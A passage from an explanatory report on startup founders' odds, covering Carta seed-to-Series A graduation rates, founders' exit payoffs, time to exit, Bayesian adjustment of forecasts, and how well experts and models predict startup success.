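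Late records probably explain much of the rest. Walker published the 17.6% on 8 November 2023, the day the youngest companies reached two years, and Carta warns that events take time to appear in its records. For example, the reported rate for the first quarter of 2022 rose from 12.1% in April 2024 to 15.4% in Carta's later fund report, although both used data up to the end of March. Raising the 17.6% by the same proportion gives about 22%. To reach that, the companies that raised after March 2021 would need a rate of about 18%, which fits a fall from 33% to 15% fairly well.

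The definitions differ too. The 2023 release covers only priced rounds, in which investors buy shares at an agreed price. It leaves out SAFEs, which are agreements to issue shares later, usually at the next priced round. Walker's *2025 Seed Fundraising Market AI and Semiconductors Lead* (2026) counts SAFE rounds of $2 million to $6 million as seed rounds. Nobody outside Carta can tell how much of the gap this difference explains.

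Founders should use the newest release of the quarterly cohort series, currently Walker's *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows* (2026), which covers 12,249 seed rounds. The 17.6% is still useful for comparing industries within the same release, but it shouldn't be compared with rates from other releases. The newest figure in any release is likely to be a little low.

### The funding market

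When a founder chooses companies to compare against, the year of the seed round matters more than the industry. In Walker's 2023 release, 44% of the financial-technology companies that raised in 2020 reached Series A within two years, compared with 39.6% in biotech and 37.2% in subscription software. For companies that raised in 2021, the rates were 22.6%, 16.4% and 17%. Some rounds are recorded late, which exaggerates the fall, but *Seed to Series A Graduation Is Falling in Every Sector* (2025) also shows a decline in every industry Walker examined.

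The cohort year therefore belongs in the reference class, as a proxy for the market in which the company looks for its next round. Seed money was plentiful in 2021, but companies that raised it then did badly because they needed a Series A in 2022 and 2023. A founder who raises today can't know what the market will be like in two years. The best they can do is take the rates from a good market and a bad one and weight them by how likely each market seems. If the markets that the 2018 and 2022 companies faced seem equally likely to recur, the three-year chance of raising another round is about 31%, halfway between the 2018 companies' 38% and the 2022 companies' 25%. Walker expects 28% to 35% in Sierra Ventures' *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data*.

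The usual confidence interval doesn't capture this uncertainty. The cohort from the first quarter of 2018 had 272 companies, so the interval around its 38% rate runs from about 32% to 44%, and the 2022 rate is well outside it. Carta's records since 2018 cover thousands of companies but perhaps only three funding markets.

A graduation rate also depends on how many companies raised a seed round. Walker attributes part of the low rate for 2021 to the large number of companies that raised seed money that year. Fewer companies may be raising it now. *Carta Data LinkedIn* (Walker, 2026) reports record valuations for early-stage companies but fewer rounds. Seed funding on Carta fell from $6.5 billion in the first half of 2025 to $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Carta Data Minute* (Walker and Neville, 2026), though records added late will shrink that drop somewhat. *Series A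 funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren't getting more chances* (Chittum, 2026) cites Crunchbase figures showing that American startups raised 60% more Series A money through October than a year earlier, but in about the same number of rounds, roughly 1,200 a year.

If 1,200 companies a year raise a Series A, the graduation rate is 30% when 4,000 companies raise seed rounds and 40% when 3,000 do. A founder who already has seed money may benefit from the higher rate, but one still looking for seed money doesn't. An investor quoted by Chittum says a company now probably needs $1 million of ARR to raise a decent seed round, an amount that used to be enough for a Series A. In the podcast, Walker agreed that the median company raising a Series A has about $3.5 million of ARR. None of the rates in the table apply yet to the founder with $150,000.

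### Series A to Series B

The chance of getting from Series A to Series B varies at least as much with the market.

| Series A raised in | Series B within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2018 | – | 25% | – |
| 2020 | 20% | 40% | 52.1% |
| 2022 | 8% | 10–15% | 21.5% |
| 2024 | 11% | About 20% expected | – |

Most of these figures come from Walker, whose February 2026 release gives the two-year rate for 2022 as 15% in the summary but 10% to 12% in the text. The Angel Capital Association's *Getting From Series A to Series B Is a Tall Task* has older Carta figures, including 9% for the third quarter of 2022 and the 2018 rate used here. A founder can treat 15% as the upper end for 2022. The three-year rates come from Sourcery's *Carta's VC Fund Performance Report*.

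These rates are close to those for seed companies, and Walker's *Seed Series A and B Startups Fail at Similar Rates* (2026) finds a similar two-year rate from Series B to the next round. Each round removes weaker companies, which could improve the odds for the rest, but investors also ask for more each time, and a company seeking a Series B competes with others that have also raised a Series A.

Few seed companies reach Series B. *Only 15 to 35 Percent of Seed Startups Reach Series B* (Walker, 2025) estimates that about 35% get there within seven years in the best market and one in five or six in a normal one. It gives 15% as a more realistic figure for today's market. In the boom years, only about 22% of companies raised a Series A within two years of seed and a Series B within another two, and fewer than 10% do now, although investors often assume this pace.

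Startups that raise one round in a good funding market may not find one when they seek the next. Companies that raised seed rounds in 2020 were unusually quick to reach Series A, but by November 2025 only 15% of them had raised a round beyond it. Many would have been looking for a Series B after 2021, when funding was scarce.

### A company two years past its seed round

Walker reports in *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down* that the median time from seed to Series A was 1.9 years in the last quarter of 2025. Like ChartMogul's milestone figures, this median covers only companies that succeeded. If 30 of 100 companies eventually raise a Series A, 15 will have done so by the median time, which matches the 14% to 17% that Sierra Ventures reports at two years. In the Carta data SaaStr summarised, a quarter of the companies that raised a Series A took longer than 3.4 years, so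 a company with enough money for 24 months may well run out before it raises.

Suppose a company raised its seed round two years ago and has no Series A yet. Its chance of raising one in the next year is a conditional rate, like the survival rates for businesses of a given age:

- Q1 2018 cohort: (38 − 30.6) / (100 − 30.6), or about 11%
- 2022 cohorts: (25 − 15) / (100 − 15), or about 12%

The second figure, 12%, may be slightly high, because the 15% two-year rate comes from an early release. If the true rate was 17%, the chance is about 10%. But the calculation includes companies that had already closed or been sold. If they made up 15% of the companies without a Series A, the chance for a company still operating is about 14%.

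A very good market would help less than a founder might hope. Of the companies that raised seed rounds in 2019, 27.5% raised again within two years, and 49.1% of those from the first quarter had done so within four. So roughly 30% of the companies that hadn't raised by year two did so over the next two years, or about 16% a year, in a period that included the 2021 boom. A reasonable forecast for the next twelve months is between 10% and 16%, and a company with only six months of cash has about half that chance.

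The lower end seems more likely for a company that isn't built around AI, because Walker reports that investors now seem to prefer new AI startups to companies that raised a seed round four years ago.

Many companies in this position raise a bridge round, a smaller top-up meant to last until the next full round. Axios' *Venture capital is stalling at seed* (2025) reports that 46% of seed deals on Carta were bridges in early 2025, up from 31% in 2022. Carta doesn't count a bridge as graduation. It names each round after the class of shares in the company's charter and treats any second round with the same name as a bridge. Walker notes that companies with a bridge have historically been less likely to raise the next full round. Companies that can raise a Series A have little need for a bridge, so this doesn't show that bridges do harm. A bridge gives a founder more time, but it doesn't justify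 raising the forecast as a new investor's endorsement would.

### Funding as a measure of success

Some companies don't raise again because they don't need to. In *Graduation delayed* (2024), Walker offers two explanations for the low rates of the 2022 cohorts. Either the companies had become efficient enough to do without a Series A, or investors had raised their requirements and the companies couldn't meet them. Walker leans toward the second, and has since given an informed opinion, not based on a count, that few companies planned to stop after one round and that many of those later tried to raise more.

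Other companies are bought before they raise another round. Walker estimates that 5% to 6% of seed companies are sold before they reach Series B. If 6 of every 100 companies from 2022 had been bought and another 8 were profitable and not seeking more money, 38 rather than 24 would have had an outcome that might please their founders. I made up the 8 for illustration, and some of those sales will have paid the founders nothing, but the difference between the two totals could easily be that large.

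A new round isn't always good news either. In a down round, a company sells shares at a lower price than it did last time. Carta's *State of Private Markets* reports that down rounds made up 11.4% of rounds in the first quarter of 2026, down from a peak of 22% in 2023. They count toward graduation like any other round. Even a round at a good price usually adds to the investors' liquidation preferences and leaves the founders with a smaller share (see the next section). Companies can also raise a round without customers, and Walker points out that some AI infrastructure companies raise hundreds of millions of dollars with no revenue.

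Graduation rates get so much attention partly because fund investors use them to judge managers. Walker's *Why Seed Startup Graduation Rate to Series A Matters* (2024) explains that venture funds can take fifteen years to pay out fully, so their investors need earlier measures of performance. One is the share of a fund's companies that outside investors have since valued more highly, and the graduation rate is the benchmark for judging that share. Founders need the rate mainly when their company will run out of money without another round, because the chance of raising that round then limits the chance of any later success. If revenue from customers already covers costs, a founder can forecast revenue without estimating the chance of another round.

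## When companies exit and what founders receive

About 88% of the founders of American venture-backed companies receive nothing for their shares when the company exits. Azevedo and colleagues give this figure in the July 2026 version of their study, which covers 157,669 companies and their 248,454 founders. Founders received an average of $5.6 million after tax, but only because a few received very large sums. Among those who received anything, the median was $4.8 million.

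These estimates are still changing. In the November 2025 version, Azevedo and colleagues studied 95,968 companies and found that 84% of founders received nothing and that founders received $7.2 million on average. The newer version assumes a tax rate of 28% instead of 20%, which explains a little under half of the fall in the average. Much of the rest probably comes from newer companies and better records of failure. The number of shutdowns in the data doubled between the two versions, while sales and listings rose by less than a third.

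### From exit value to founder payoff

The calculation starts with the exit value, which is the total that all shareholders receive when the company exits.

| Outcome | Companies | Average age at exit | Average exit value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market listing | 2,669 | 7.4 years | $1,329 million |
| Acquisition | 22,640 | 7.9 years | $131 million |
| Shutdown | 57,260 | 7.8 years | $0 |
| Still operating | 75,100 | – | – |

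The study counts only listings and acquisitions as exits with any value, and they make up 31% of all exits. The share would be 43% without the 24,054 shutdowns that the study inferred using its five-year rule. But Azevedo and colleagues think even 31% is probably too high, because their sources favour successful companies. Among the 19,830 exits with a known positive value, the median value was $40 million and the mean was $283 million.

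The next step is to work out how much of the company the founders still owned. Each funding round creates new shares for investors, so the founders' percentage falls, which is called dilution:

founders' share after the round = share before × (company's value before the investment / value after it)

Azevedo and colleagues assume that founders start with 80% of the company and that friends, family and early private investors already hold the rest. They then apply the formula to each round in turn. Walker reported in July 2026 that the median software company on Carta sold 18% of its shares in a seed round, 18% in a Series A and 12% in a Series B. Founders who started with 80% would have 0.80 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.88, or 47%, after all three rounds. The formula leaves out shares set aside for staff, which would lower the founders' stake further.

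Founders lose more in a down round because earlier investors usually have a right to extra shares when the share price falls. Suppose a company was worth $50 million after its last round and the founders own half of it. It then raises $10 million from new investors who value it at $20 million before the investment. Ordinary dilution would leave the founders with 33%, but the study's formula, which includes the extra shares, leaves them with 25%. If the new investors valued the company at $5 million, the founders would have nothing. The formula is somewhat harsh on founders because it gives the same protection to every other earlier shareholder, including friends and family.

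Founders owned an average of 36% at exit in companies that listed or were acquired, and nothing in 19% of them. The 36% is probably too high because the calculation ignores 78,969 of the 288,021 recorded deals, which have neither a size nor a valuation. It therefore counts shares that founders sold in those deals as still theirs. Azevedo and colleagues estimated the valuations for another 83,063 deals from the size and number of the round.

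As a group, founders receive their share of the exit value, after allowing for the investors' liquidation preferences. In 81% of cases, they receive nothing. The published shares imply a figure of about 75%, since 31% of exits have value and founders own something in 81% of those. Leaving out the 5,479 sales and listings with no known value raises the implied figure to 79%, which may explain most of the difference.

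The last step divides the money between individual founders. Few acquired companies publish who owned what, but American companies that go public must file a document naming their major shareholders. Azevedo and colleagues collected these filings for 1,300 companies with 2,898 founders. 25% of founders held all of the founders' shares, often because there was only one founder, and 39% held none. For every company in the full dataset, the researchers drew ten founder shares at random from this distribution, multiplied each by the founders' joint payoff and deducted tax. The founders as a group receive something in 19% of cases, and 61% of founders hold a share, so about 12% of founders receive any money.

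### A few enormous payoffs

The published percentiles show how quickly the chances fall as the payoff rises.

| After-tax payoff | Share of all founders who receive more |
|---|---|
| $0 | 12% |
| $4.8 million | 6% |
| $65.6 million | 1.2% |
| $661 million | 0.12% |

Between the last two rows, the payoff rises tenfold and the number of founders falls to a tenth. This pattern is a power law, in which multiplying the payoff threshold by k divides the share of founders above it by k^α, where α is estimated from the data. A smaller α means that very large payoffs are less rare. Azevedo and colleagues estimate α at 1.00 for founder payoffs above $100 million and 1.12 for company exit values above $1 billion.

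With an α of 1, a tenth as many founders receive between $1 billion and $10 billion as between $100 million and $1 billion, but each receives about ten times as much, so the two groups receive the same total. The next tenfold range would add the same amount again. The average therefore never settles as the sample grows, because it depends on the largest few exits so far. If the pattern had no upper limit, the average would be infinite.

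SpaceX's listing accounted for $1.7 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion of venture-backed exit value in the first half of 2026, according to Carta's *For startups seeking an exit in 2026, AI-powered growth is the difference* (2026). The 19,830 exits with known values in the study total about $5.6 trillion. Adding SpaceX would raise their mean value from $283 million to about $369 million and leave the median at $40 million.

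The average payoff of $5.6 million is a poor forecast for any one founder. The top 1% of founders receive 79% of the money, so the other 99% average about $1.2 million. Without the top 2%, the average is about $630,000. The median founder receives nothing in every version of the calculation. A random group of 100 founders has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1%. The average matters more to an investor who can hold shares in hundreds of companies. A founder who dislikes risk would value the uncertain payoff at far less than its average, as the later section on offers explains.

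### How the odds change as a company raises money

The 12% chance applies to a founder whose company has raised any venture capital, regardless of how far the company has progressed. Azevedo and colleagues also report exit values for companies that reached a given number of funding rounds, counting only those with a known outcome.

| Rounds reached | Companies | Exits with any value | Median exit value, if any |
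|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77,421 | 27% | $40 million |
| 2 | 52,367 | 31% | $52 million |
| 3 | 29,254 | 41% | $72 million |
| 4 | 17,804 | 48% | $94 million |
| 5 | 11,276 | 53% | $116 million |
| 7 | 4,621 | 61% | $171 million |

The odds improve with each funding round, but 39% of companies still ended up worthless after seven rounds. Even among companies that investors had valued at $100 million or more, 32% were worth nothing at exit, and about another 6% sold for less than $100 million.

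These values are for the whole company, and they rise partly because investors have put in more money, which they usually recover first. By Walker's medians, a software company that has completed seed, Series A and Series B rounds has raised about $43.5 million. If it sold for $40 million, the study's median, its founders would normally receive nothing. Founders also tend to own less of the companies with the largest exits.

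The improvement in the third column therefore does not apply directly to founders' payoffs. The chance that founders receive anything must be lower than the chance that the company is worth something, and the gap may widen as the company raises more money.

### Founders who left before the exit

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the 39% of founders with no shares in the filings received nothing. Some left with very little, such as Ronald Wayne, who sold his stake in Apple for $800. But most of Facebook's five founders had left before it listed, and all of them became rich. A founder who sold shares privately before the listing, or whose remaining stake was too small to report, would count as unpaid. So would someone wrongly labelled as a founder in a database.

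The assumption can't change the share of founders who receive nothing by much. If all of these people had been paid something, that share would fall from 88% to 81%, because founders as a group receive nothing in 81% of cases. If half had been paid, it would be about 85%. The average of $5.6 million would stay the same because the founders' total doesn't depend on how they divide it. But if all had been paid, the average among paid founders would fall from $47.3 million to about $30 million, because the total would be spread over 19% of founders instead of 12%.

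The 39% figure may be too high for most exits because it comes from companies that listed, while about nine in ten of the exits with any value were acquisitions. In the Carta data that Sierra Ventures reports, slightly over 25% of two-founder teams lose a co-founder by year four, or about one founder in eight. If teams kept losing founders at that pace, about 22% of founders would have left by year eight, the typical age at acquisition. Even if all of them received nothing, about 85% of founders overall would receive nothing.

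Founders who leave often keep some of their shares. Founders usually earn their shares over several years, which is known as vesting, so one who leaves after three years of a four-year schedule would normally keep three quarters of them. A reasonable estimate is that 81% to 88% of founders receive nothing, and the middle of that range seems more likely than either end.

### Why an older study was more encouraging

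In 2008, Hall and Woodward asked the same question about venture-backed companies that started from 1987 onward and found that 73% paid their founders nothing. About 16% paid the founders up to $20 million between them, 9% paid $20 million to $100 million, and just over 2% paid more. These amounts are in 2006 dollars, and companies had about two founders on average. In the abstract of their 2010 article, they again report that almost three quarters of founders received nothing.

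The closest newer equivalent to this 73% is the 81% of cases in which founders as a group receive nothing, because Hall and Woodward didn't make a separate allowance for founders who left. The newer 88% treats departed founders as unpaid, which accounts for about half of the apparent 15-point worsening from 73%.

The other half probably reflects differences in the records more than differences in founders' luck. Databases are more likely to miss companies that failed, and Azevedo and colleagues have 34,356 companies founded in 1987–2008, against 22,004 in the final version of the older study. They also found that companies founded before 1995 had much higher average exit values than later ones, even when they exited at the same age. The dot-com boom doesn't seem to explain this, so the most likely reason is that the older records left out many poor exits.

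The gap between the studies is far larger when measured per year of work. Azevedo and colleagues put the expected payoff at $350,000 a year, compared with about $2.4 million in Hall and Woodward's results, both in 2025 dollars. This yearly payoff is the chance of an exit in a given year multiplied by the average payoff. Both studies estimate what a startup would be worth to someone who doesn't mind risk, at several salaries the person could earn elsewhere. A higher outside salary reduces that value more when companies take longer to exit, so the exit rate can be worked out from the published values. Dividing the expected yearly payoff by that rate gives the average payoff.

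| Study | Implied exit rate per year | Implied average payoff per founder | Expected payoff per year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Woodward | About 20% | About $12 million | $2.4 million |
| Azevedo and colleagues, companies founded 1987–2008 | 5.5% | $12.9 million | $708,000 |
| Azevedo and colleagues, all companies | 6.2% | $5.6 million | $350,000 |

These are approximate for the older study, which let the exit rate vary with age and published rounded values. (Its 2010 abstract gives average exit cash of $5.8 million, or $9.2 million in 2025 dollars. That is the same as its value for the whole opportunity after discounting and lost salary, so the cash itself was probably higher.)

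For companies founded in the same period, the two studies imply similar average payoffs. They differ mainly in how long founders waited, which was about five years in one study and eighteen in the other. The newer study's better records of failures should have lowered its average, but it also follows these companies until 2025, so it can include large exits that came late. The average for all companies may have fallen to $5.6 million because those founded since 2008 have had less time to produce late exits, and the payoff figures cover only companies that have already exited.

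The missing payoffs could be large. PitchBook-NVCA (2026) estimate that venture-backed companies yet to exit are worth more than the cumulative value of exits, even after the SpaceX listing. Those estimates rely on the prices investors last paid, and the companies may sell for much less. Even so, companies still operating may end up differently from those that exited early, which matters to a founder who has recently raised money.

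### How long an exit takes

Azevedo and colleagues found that companies that had exited were 8.1 years old on average, but the exit rate they fitted, 6.2% a year, implies an average of 16.1 years to exit. Both figures come from the same data, but the 8.1-year average leaves out the 75,100 companies that were still operating.

The totals in the study's summary table roughly reproduce the longer estimate. The 82,569 companies that exited had operated for an average of about 7.8 years (slightly less than the 8.1 given in the text), or 644,000 years in total. Those still operating were about nine years old on average, adding another 676,000 years. Dividing the number of exits by the combined 1.32 million years gives a rate of about 6.3% a year. At a constant 6.2%, the average time to exit is 1 / 0.062, or 16.1 years, and half of all companies exit within about 11 years.

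By the same calculation, about 4.3% of companies shut down each year, 1.7% are acquired and 0.2% go public. At these rates, 19% of companies would shut down in their first five years, 7% would be acquired, 1% would go public and 73% would still be operating.

A constant exit rate is convenient but hard to believe, because it implies that a ten-year-old company would wait another 16.1 years for an exit on average, just like a new one. It also doesn't fit how companies enter the data. Companies are counted only if they survive long enough to raise venture capital, so almost no exits are recorded between founding and first funding. If companies raised their first round at age two on average, removing those two years for every company would raise the exit rate to about 8.2% a year and cut the average wait, now counted from the first round, to about 12 years.

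Acquisitions also seem to become more common with age. SaaStr's *What Are the Odds You Get Acquired Within 5 Years* reports that about 5% of startups on Carta were acquired in their first five years. A constant acquisition rate would imply 7%. Walker's *1.2 Percent of Carta Startups Were Acquired in H1 2025* reports that 1.2% of Carta's startups were acquired in the first half of 2025, compared with 2.8% of those that had raised a Series E or later. The 2.8% figure is imprecise because it is based on only ten acquisitions.

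Carta doesn't know what the founders received in these sales. Some were probably acqui-hires, in which the buyer mainly wants the staff. SaaStr guesses that only a third of early acquisitions make anyone much money, which would put the chance of a good sale within five years at 1% to 1.5%.

Hall and Woodward found that the best exits came early. The median company exited after just over four years, and companies that exited between their first and second years produced over a quarter of the total value. Companies that paid their founders nothing tended to take longer. However, their data include the dot-com boom, when very young companies could go public. In the newer data, companies that went public did so at an average age of 7.4 years, and those that failed did so at 7.8. So a founder today has little reason to think that a company without an exit by year five has missed its best chance.

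Listings in particular now come late in a company's life. Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2025) gives the median age of American companies at listing for every year since 1980.

| Year | Listings | Median age, all companies | Median age, technology | Median age, life science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 476 | 5 years | 4 years | 5.5 years |
| 2010 | 91 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| 2021 | 311 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
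| 2022 | 38 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| 2025 | 90 | 12 | 12 | 7 |

Life-science companies list much younger because they often go public to pay for research before they have any sales. Technology companies also need to be much larger to list than they once did. Their median annual sales at listing were about $23 million in 1999 and $90 million in 2025, in 2024 dollars.

Azevedo and colleagues' average of 7.4 years at listing is lower than Ritter's figures partly because their data cover four decades, including the boom years. Their data also include only companies founded since 1987, so any that listed in 1995 were at most eight years old. Ritter includes companies without venture capital, and counts the age of a company that had been through a buyout from the year the original business was founded, which raises the median. For a software company planning a listing now, 12 years is the better starting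 point, although it describes only companies that listed.

The number of listings fell from 311 in 2021 to 38 in 2022, so the exit rate depends on the market at least as much as on the company's age. Acquisitions have done better recently. Carta counted 421 acquisitions among its customers in the first half of 2026, the most it has recorded in any first half.

Walker, in *Most Acquired Startups Raised Less Than 50 Million*, reports that about half of acquired startups had raised less than $10 million and fewer than one in ten had raised $100 million or more. Walker also argues that a company now needs to be worth at least $3 billion to list, which leaves many companies too expensive to sell and too small to go public. The threshold appears lower in Ritter's data, where the median technology company that listed in 2025 had sales of $92.5 million and the median offer price valued companies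 at 11.8 times their sales, so a typical one was worth around $1 billion.

### Companies without venture capital

There is no good estimate of how many founders sell companies that never raised venture capital, or of what they receive, because no dataset as broad as the two payoff studies follows these companies from founding to sale. Business brokers and online marketplaces publish sale prices, but these don't show how many owners tried to sell and couldn't.

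Companies without investors almost never list on a stock exchange. Ritter counts 2,824 American listings from 2001 to 2025, of which 1,478 had venture backing and 639 came from buyout funds. That leaves 707, or about 28 a year, while millions of businesses start each year. A founder without investors can leave this outcome out of a forecast.

Private sales are far more common, at least for ordinary businesses. Among the new owners in Cooper and colleagues' survey, about three had bought their business for every seven who had started one. The same shop can be sold several times, so this doesn't mean that three founders in ten will find a buyer. Someone who buys a shop also gets a location and regular customers, so the figure is a poor guide to the sale of small software companies.

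Venture-backed founders who were paid anything received a median of $4.8 million. The founder with $150,000 in revenue and no investors would receive the same amount from a sale at about $6.7 million, if they were the sole owner and the same 28% tax applied. That price is much lower than the $40 million median for venture-backed exits with any value, but it is still about 45 times this founder's current revenue.

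## Adjusting the rate to a particular company

Combining the broad class with twelve close comparables gave the founder with $150,000 in revenue a 17.5% chance of reaching $1 million of ARR within three years of first revenue. That forecast uses only the facts that put the company in those classes. The founder also knows whether customers are renewing, how the co-founders get on and what investors have said, and some of this should change the forecast. The founder can use Bayes' rule to calculate by how much.

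### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common a piece of evidence is among companies that succeed than among those that don't. Suppose the founder's existing customers pay more in total than they did a year ago, even after cancellations. Suppose this was true at the same stage of 60% of the companies that later reached $1 million and 30% of those that never did. The likelihood ratio is then 60 / 30, or 2. A chance of 17.5% is odds of 0.212 (17.5 / 82.5). Multiplying those odds by 2 gives 0.424, which is a chance of about 30% (0.424 / 1.424).

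If the customers had been paying less, the likelihood ratio would have been 40 / 70, or 0.57, and the forecast would have fallen to about 11%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible forecasts average 17.5%, the same as the forecast before the evidence. So a founder who plans to raise the forecast if customers renew has to be willing to lower it if they cancel. Renewals don't test demand if the founder would treat cancellations only as useful lessons.

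Founders often consider only how common a trait is among successful founders. Nearly all successful founders worked long hours, but so did most of the others. If the shares were 95% and 90%, the likelihood ratio would be 1.06 and the forecast would rise from 17.5% to 18.3%.

Raising a forecast from 10% to 50% moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, so it takes evidence that is nine times as common among companies that succeed as among those that fail. People can easily underestimate how much evidence this requires because the probability rises only fivefold.

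### Evidence that overlaps

A founder with several pieces of evidence can multiply the likelihood ratios, but only if the pieces are independent of each other both among companies that succeed and among companies that fail. Revenue growth and investor interest usually aren't independent, because investors look at growth.

An investor's offer shouldn't raise a forecast that already accounts for growth if the offer tells the founder nothing more about the company's chances. Suppose half of the companies that succeed were growing fast at this stage, compared with a quarter of the rest, a ratio of 2. Investors make offers to 80% of fast-growing companies and 20% of slow-growing ones, and know nothing else that helps predict success. Half of the eventual successes then get an offer, compared with 35% of the rest, a ratio of 1.43. A founder with both fast growth and an offer might multiply the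 two ratios, get 2.86 and forecast a 38% chance of success. But fast-growing companies get offers equally often whether or not they go on to succeed, so the right ratio is 2 and the right forecast is 30%.

The founder should therefore ask how much more common the second piece of evidence is among successes that had the first than among failures that also had it. An offer from an investor who has studied the technology and spoken to customers could still raise the estimate, but by less than it would on its own.

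In *When Career Data Runs Out*, Ihlamur (2026) predicted founders' success from structured records of their careers, then added nine features that a language model extracted from a written summary of each career. The new features took up 26% of the prediction model's weight but didn't improve its predictions, because the summaries came from the same records. The score had risen slightly when only two thirds of the founders had the new features, so it would have been easy to stop there and report an improvement.

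An investor's ratings of different aspects of a company also overlap. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied more than 8,000 companies that a Chicago venture capital firm considered between 2015 and 2021. The firm scored 366 of them on team, market, product and prospects for an exit, and companies that scored high on one tended to score high on the others. Praise from one investor for a company's team, market and product is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

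### What predicts growth

The strongest signals come from business registrations. *The State of American Entrepreneurship* (Guzman and Stern, 2016) used registries in 32 American states from 1988 to 2014 to estimate each new company's chance of a stock market listing or a high-value sale. SciTechDaily puts the sample at almost 28 million registrations. In an early version of the study, the 5% of companies with the best estimated chances produced 69% of these outcomes, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 14 (69 / 5). *The Startup Cartography Project*, which uses similar data, reports that a Delaware corporation that files for a patent within a year is 84 times as likely to grow as a partnership or limited liability company registered in its home state.

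The figure of 84 compares two extremes, not a Delaware company with an average one. Both figures also mostly reflect the difference between startups and ordinary small businesses. Founders who want venture capital usually register in Delaware, while someone opening a café seldom does. In a reference class of venture-backed companies, nearly all are already registered there, so the ratio is close to 1. Re-registering the café in Delaware wouldn't improve its chances either, because registration is only a sign of the owner's ambitions.

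Founder age is less useful than headlines imply. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) linked American administrative records on firms, workers and owners, and found that the founders of the fastest-growing 1 in 1,000 new companies were 45 on average when they started. The results were similar in high-technology sectors and startup hubs. This is good evidence against the idea that the best founders are in their twenties, but a likelihood ratio also depends on the ages of other founders, many of whom are middle-aged too. If 30% of the top founders and 25% of the others were between 45 and 54, the ratio for that age group would be only 1.2.

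Azoulay and colleagues also found that founders with experience in the startup's specific industry succeeded much more often. Older founders have had more time to gain that experience, so adjusting for both age and experience partly counts the same advantage twice. A 45-year-old founder who has already raised the estimate for ten years of selling software to hospitals should probably not raise it again for age.

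There is little research on early revenue growth, though it seems like the best evidence a young company can have. In Poyar's data, companies growing by 20% a month at $1 million of ARR had less than twice the usual odds of reaching $20 million, a likelihood ratio below 2. Fafchamps and Woodruff modelled the later performance of firms in a Ghanaian business-plan competition, with starting sales and profits among the predictors. *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, by McKenzie and Sansone, reports that the model explained 46% of the variation in later staff numbers but only 23% in sales and 14% in profits. Those firms had been running for nine years on average, so an eighteen-month-old startup's early sales are probably a weaker guide.

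Who invests also helps to predict the outcome. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, found that investments by venture capitalists with five past successes were about 7 percentage points more likely to succeed, or 47% above the average rate. This implies an average success rate of about 15% and a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. They can't tell whether these investors choose better companies or help them more, but either explanation raises the forecast for a founder who already has such an investor.

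### How well experts and models pick winners

Experts can sometimes tell good ventures from bad by reading about them, but apparently not in software. *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) used records from a mentoring programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The mentors, who were experienced entrepreneurs and executives, read a short, standardised summary of each new venture and said whether they would like to work with it, without meeting the founders. Founders never learned how many mentors had been interested, and the programme normally gave each venture only two to four mentors to start with, so high interest was unlikely to cause the success it predicted.

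Among 652 ventures, 22.4% reached the point of regular sales. When mentors' interest was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large difference, the chance rose by 3.8 points. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which would raise an estimate of 17.5% to about 20%. Much of this predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry, and Scott and colleagues suspect that combining many different opinions produced it. One industry veteran's enthusiasm is therefore probably even weaker evidence.

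The published version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, covers 537 ventures and 251 experts. The experts could tell stronger ventures from weaker ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web and mobile, or business software. A medical device may already have a patent or laboratory results to assess, whereas a software idea can change completely after its first few customers.

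McKenzie and Sansone compared experts with statistical models in YouWiN!, a Nigerian competition that received almost 24,000 applications. Twenty trained judges scored business plans averaging 13,000 words on ten criteria, typically spending 30 to 45 minutes on each. Winners received grants of almost $50,000 on average. Three years later, McKenzie and Sansone looked at survival, staff, sales and profits for more than 1,050 winners and a similar number of other entrants. They analysed the two groups separately because the grants helped the winners.

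The judges' scores were unrelated to survival, sales or profits in either group. Among the winners, they were weakly related to staff numbers, but this relation faded after allowing for the size of the grant. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted which entrants without grants would be in business, when tested on entrants that the models hadn't seen.

| Method | Correct predictions of survival |
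|---|---|
| Giving every business the same prediction | 58.8% |
| Judges' scores | No better than that |
| Founder's score on a short abstract-reasoning test | 67.1% |
| A simple model using a few traits chosen by economists | 67.1% |
| Machine learning with 566 possible predictors | 60.2–66.2% |

The machine-learning methods mostly used the same kinds of predictors as the economists, such as age and ability, so they added little. No method was good at identifying the very best businesses. The better ones typically found about 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, compared with 10% for random picks and 13% to 16% for the judges. A method that finds 20% has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. But each test group contained only about 21 top firms, so the difference between 10% and 20% is roughly two companies.

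The Chicago firm in Jang and Kaplan's study did better. Among startups in its home region, 32% of the companies it invested in later raised at least $10 million, compared with 15% of those it scored and rejected and 7% of those it didn't score. Relative to all the companies it saw, an investment from this firm had a likelihood ratio of about 5.5. Its own cheques averaged only $110,000, so they can't explain much of the difference directly, though its backing may have attracted other investors.

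Its team score predicted whether a company would raise its first $1 million, but not whether it would raise $10 million or stay in business. Companies with higher product scores, which included customers' response, were more likely to raise over $10 million and over $25 million, and less likely to fail. An earlier study of funding rounds, which *PHBench* cites, found a similar shift from team to market traction as companies matured. Investors' enthusiasm for a team therefore seems to be better evidence about the next round than about the business.

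### Language models and founder profiles

In *VCBench*, language models use the education and earlier careers of 9,000 American founders to predict which will succeed. A founder counts as successful if their company is sold or listed at a value of more than $500 million, or raises more than $500 million in funding. The share of successful founders in the dataset is 9%, which was set artificially above the real rate of 1.9%.

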